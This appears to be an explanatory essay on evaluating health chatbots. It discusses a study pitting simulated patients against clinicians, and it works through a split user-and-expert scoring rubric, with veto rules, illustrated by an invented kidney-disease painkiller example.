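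In the second experiment, the researchers trained the chatbot on all five survey qualities plus safety. Its advantage in safety over the untrained version shrank to 52.3% against 46.8% and was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to spreading the training over more objectives. They also argue that including safety in the objective prevents the chatbot from pleasing patients at its expense. A weighted sum can't guarantee that, because a large enough gain in empathy will outweigh any limited loss of safety.

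Six licensed clinicians then compared this chatbot's answers with those of the untrained version on 100 questions. The simulated patients had preferred the trained chatbot on nearly every question, but a majority of the clinicians preferred it on only 64. The reported agreement rates imply that a majority preferred the untrained version on about 27 and that the clinicians were tied on about 9. Their preference for the trained chatbot was also weaker on safety and overall quality than on qualities such as empathy.

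The clinicians favoured the trained chatbot overall but differed with the simulated patients on about a third of the questions. It's hard to say who was right on those, because the clinicians agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety. Even with such low agreement, a clear overall preference can emerge if each clinician leans slightly towards the trained chatbot on every question.

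Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that their simulated patients can stand in for expert judgment, because the simulated patients matched the clinicians' majority about as well as individual clinicians did. For overall preference, though, a judge that always chose the trained chatbot without reading anything would have matched the majority just as often. Such a judge could not help decide which answer is better for a particular question.

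No one who knew a poster's situation firsthand took part in the comparisons either. The posts came from strangers on Reddit, the people surveyed had described their general preferences, and the clinicians saw only the text. The method can balance what patients as a group want against what clinicians consider safe, but it can't reveal that a particular poster has already tried the therapy both chatbots recommend.

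### A split rubric for the painkiller question

A developer could combine these ideas for one user by dividing the rubric according to who can judge each part. The user would score whether the answer fits their aims, whether they could follow it, and whether it accurately reflects their situation. An expert, given the facts about the user, would score the answer's correctness and safety. None of the studies above tested this exact division. Samiksha's raters found accuracy harder to judge than clarity, which is a reason to leave accuracy to experts. Another reason to collect both sets of ratings is that patients' and clinicians' ratings were largely unrelated in Google's trial of visit preparation.

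Users' scores should not count as evidence of correctness. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India that asked people which chatbot's advice they would accept, one that followed medical guidelines or one that followed local norms. That question belongs in the user's half of the rubric because it measures acceptance.

An expert needs to know the user's situation mainly to judge how likely harm is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella re-scored real ChatGPT health conversations from four countries after adding what was known about the user's health. Depending on the country, 35% to 42% of the conversations seemed more likely to cause harm with this information, and 9% to 13% seemed less likely to. Severity ratings changed less often.

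Suppose the headache patient has told the chatbot that they have kidney disease and that acetaminophen didn't help last time. The chatbot offers three answers, and the user and the expert score them from 0 to 10. The scores are invented, and a high safety score means low risk.

| | Ibuprofen with food | Acetaminophen again | Call the kidney clinic first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User: fits my aims** | 9 | 2 | 4 |
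| **User: I could do it** | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| **User: understood my situation** | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| **Expert: correct** | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| **Expert: safe** | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| **Average of all five scores** | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| **Average of the two halves** | 5.25 | 5.75 | 6.25 |

Ibuprofen ranks first if the developer averages all five scores, but last if the developer averages each person's scores and then averages the two results. The ranking changes because the user's half has three lines and the expert's has two, which gives the expert 40% of the weight in the first method and 50% in the second. Ibuprofen ranks above the clinic whenever the expert has less than about 42% of the weight. A developer using the first method who added another line about tone to the user's half would reduce the weight of medical safety, perhaps without realising it.

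Under a veto, either person can reject an answer by scoring it below 3 on any criterion. The expert rejects ibuprofen because of the danger to the kidneys, and the user rejects acetaminophen because it has already failed, which leaves only the call to the clinic. A high score for convenience can't offset the danger to the kidneys, and the weights no longer matter.

A veto can also add little protection while rejecting many good answers. Suppose the expert catches 80% of dangerous answers and the user independently catches 20%. Together they catch 84%, slightly more than the expert alone. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, together they reject 19%. If each of the five criteria had a separate 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good answer, the developer would lose 41% of good answers. Adding more experts makes this worse, because the strictest one decides. A psychiatrist like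 Rater C in Jafari and colleagues' study, who wanted every reply to say that it came from an AI, could reject almost everything.

Sometimes the two people will reject every answer, so the developer needs a fallback, such as having the chatbot ask another question or refer the user to a professional. A reasonable compromise is to allow vetoes only for serious problems, such as a dangerous dose or a step the user cannot take, and to average the two people's scores for each remaining answer.

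The expert's veto also shouldn't settle matters that are the patient's to decide, such as how much risk to accept for an important day at work. The expert can reject an answer that hides or understates the risk to the kidneys. If an answer explains the risk accurately and leaves the choice to the patient, whether the expert should reject it depends partly on how severe the harm could be.

Suppose the user doesn't mention the kidney disease. The expert sees only the facts the user gave, assumes a healthy adult with a headache, and scores ibuprofen 8 for correctness and 7 for safety. The user's scores remain 9, 10 and 8, since the user doesn't know the chatbot has misunderstood anything. The average rises to 8.4 and nobody uses a veto, so both methods approve the wrong drug. The close agreement between user and expert also makes the answer look better supported than it is.

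The expert can reduce this risk by naming, before scoring the answer, the missing facts that would change the score. For ibuprofen, kidney disease would be near the top of the list. The chatbot could then ask the user about it, and the expert could score the new answer. This is a short version of the exchange of coarse facts that Bedaywi and colleagues propose. The rubric could also give points for asking, as HealthBench does.

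Even a direct question will miss the many people who don't know they have kidney disease. By the CDC's estimates, if 1,000 typical American adults asked about a headache, about 122 people with the disease and 860 without it would truthfully say they knew of no kidney problem. The expert would still have to score the answer for that whole group. If ibuprofen is 1 point better than acetaminophen for each of the 860 without the disease, recommending it is better on average only if it is less than about 7 points worse for each of the 122 with it.
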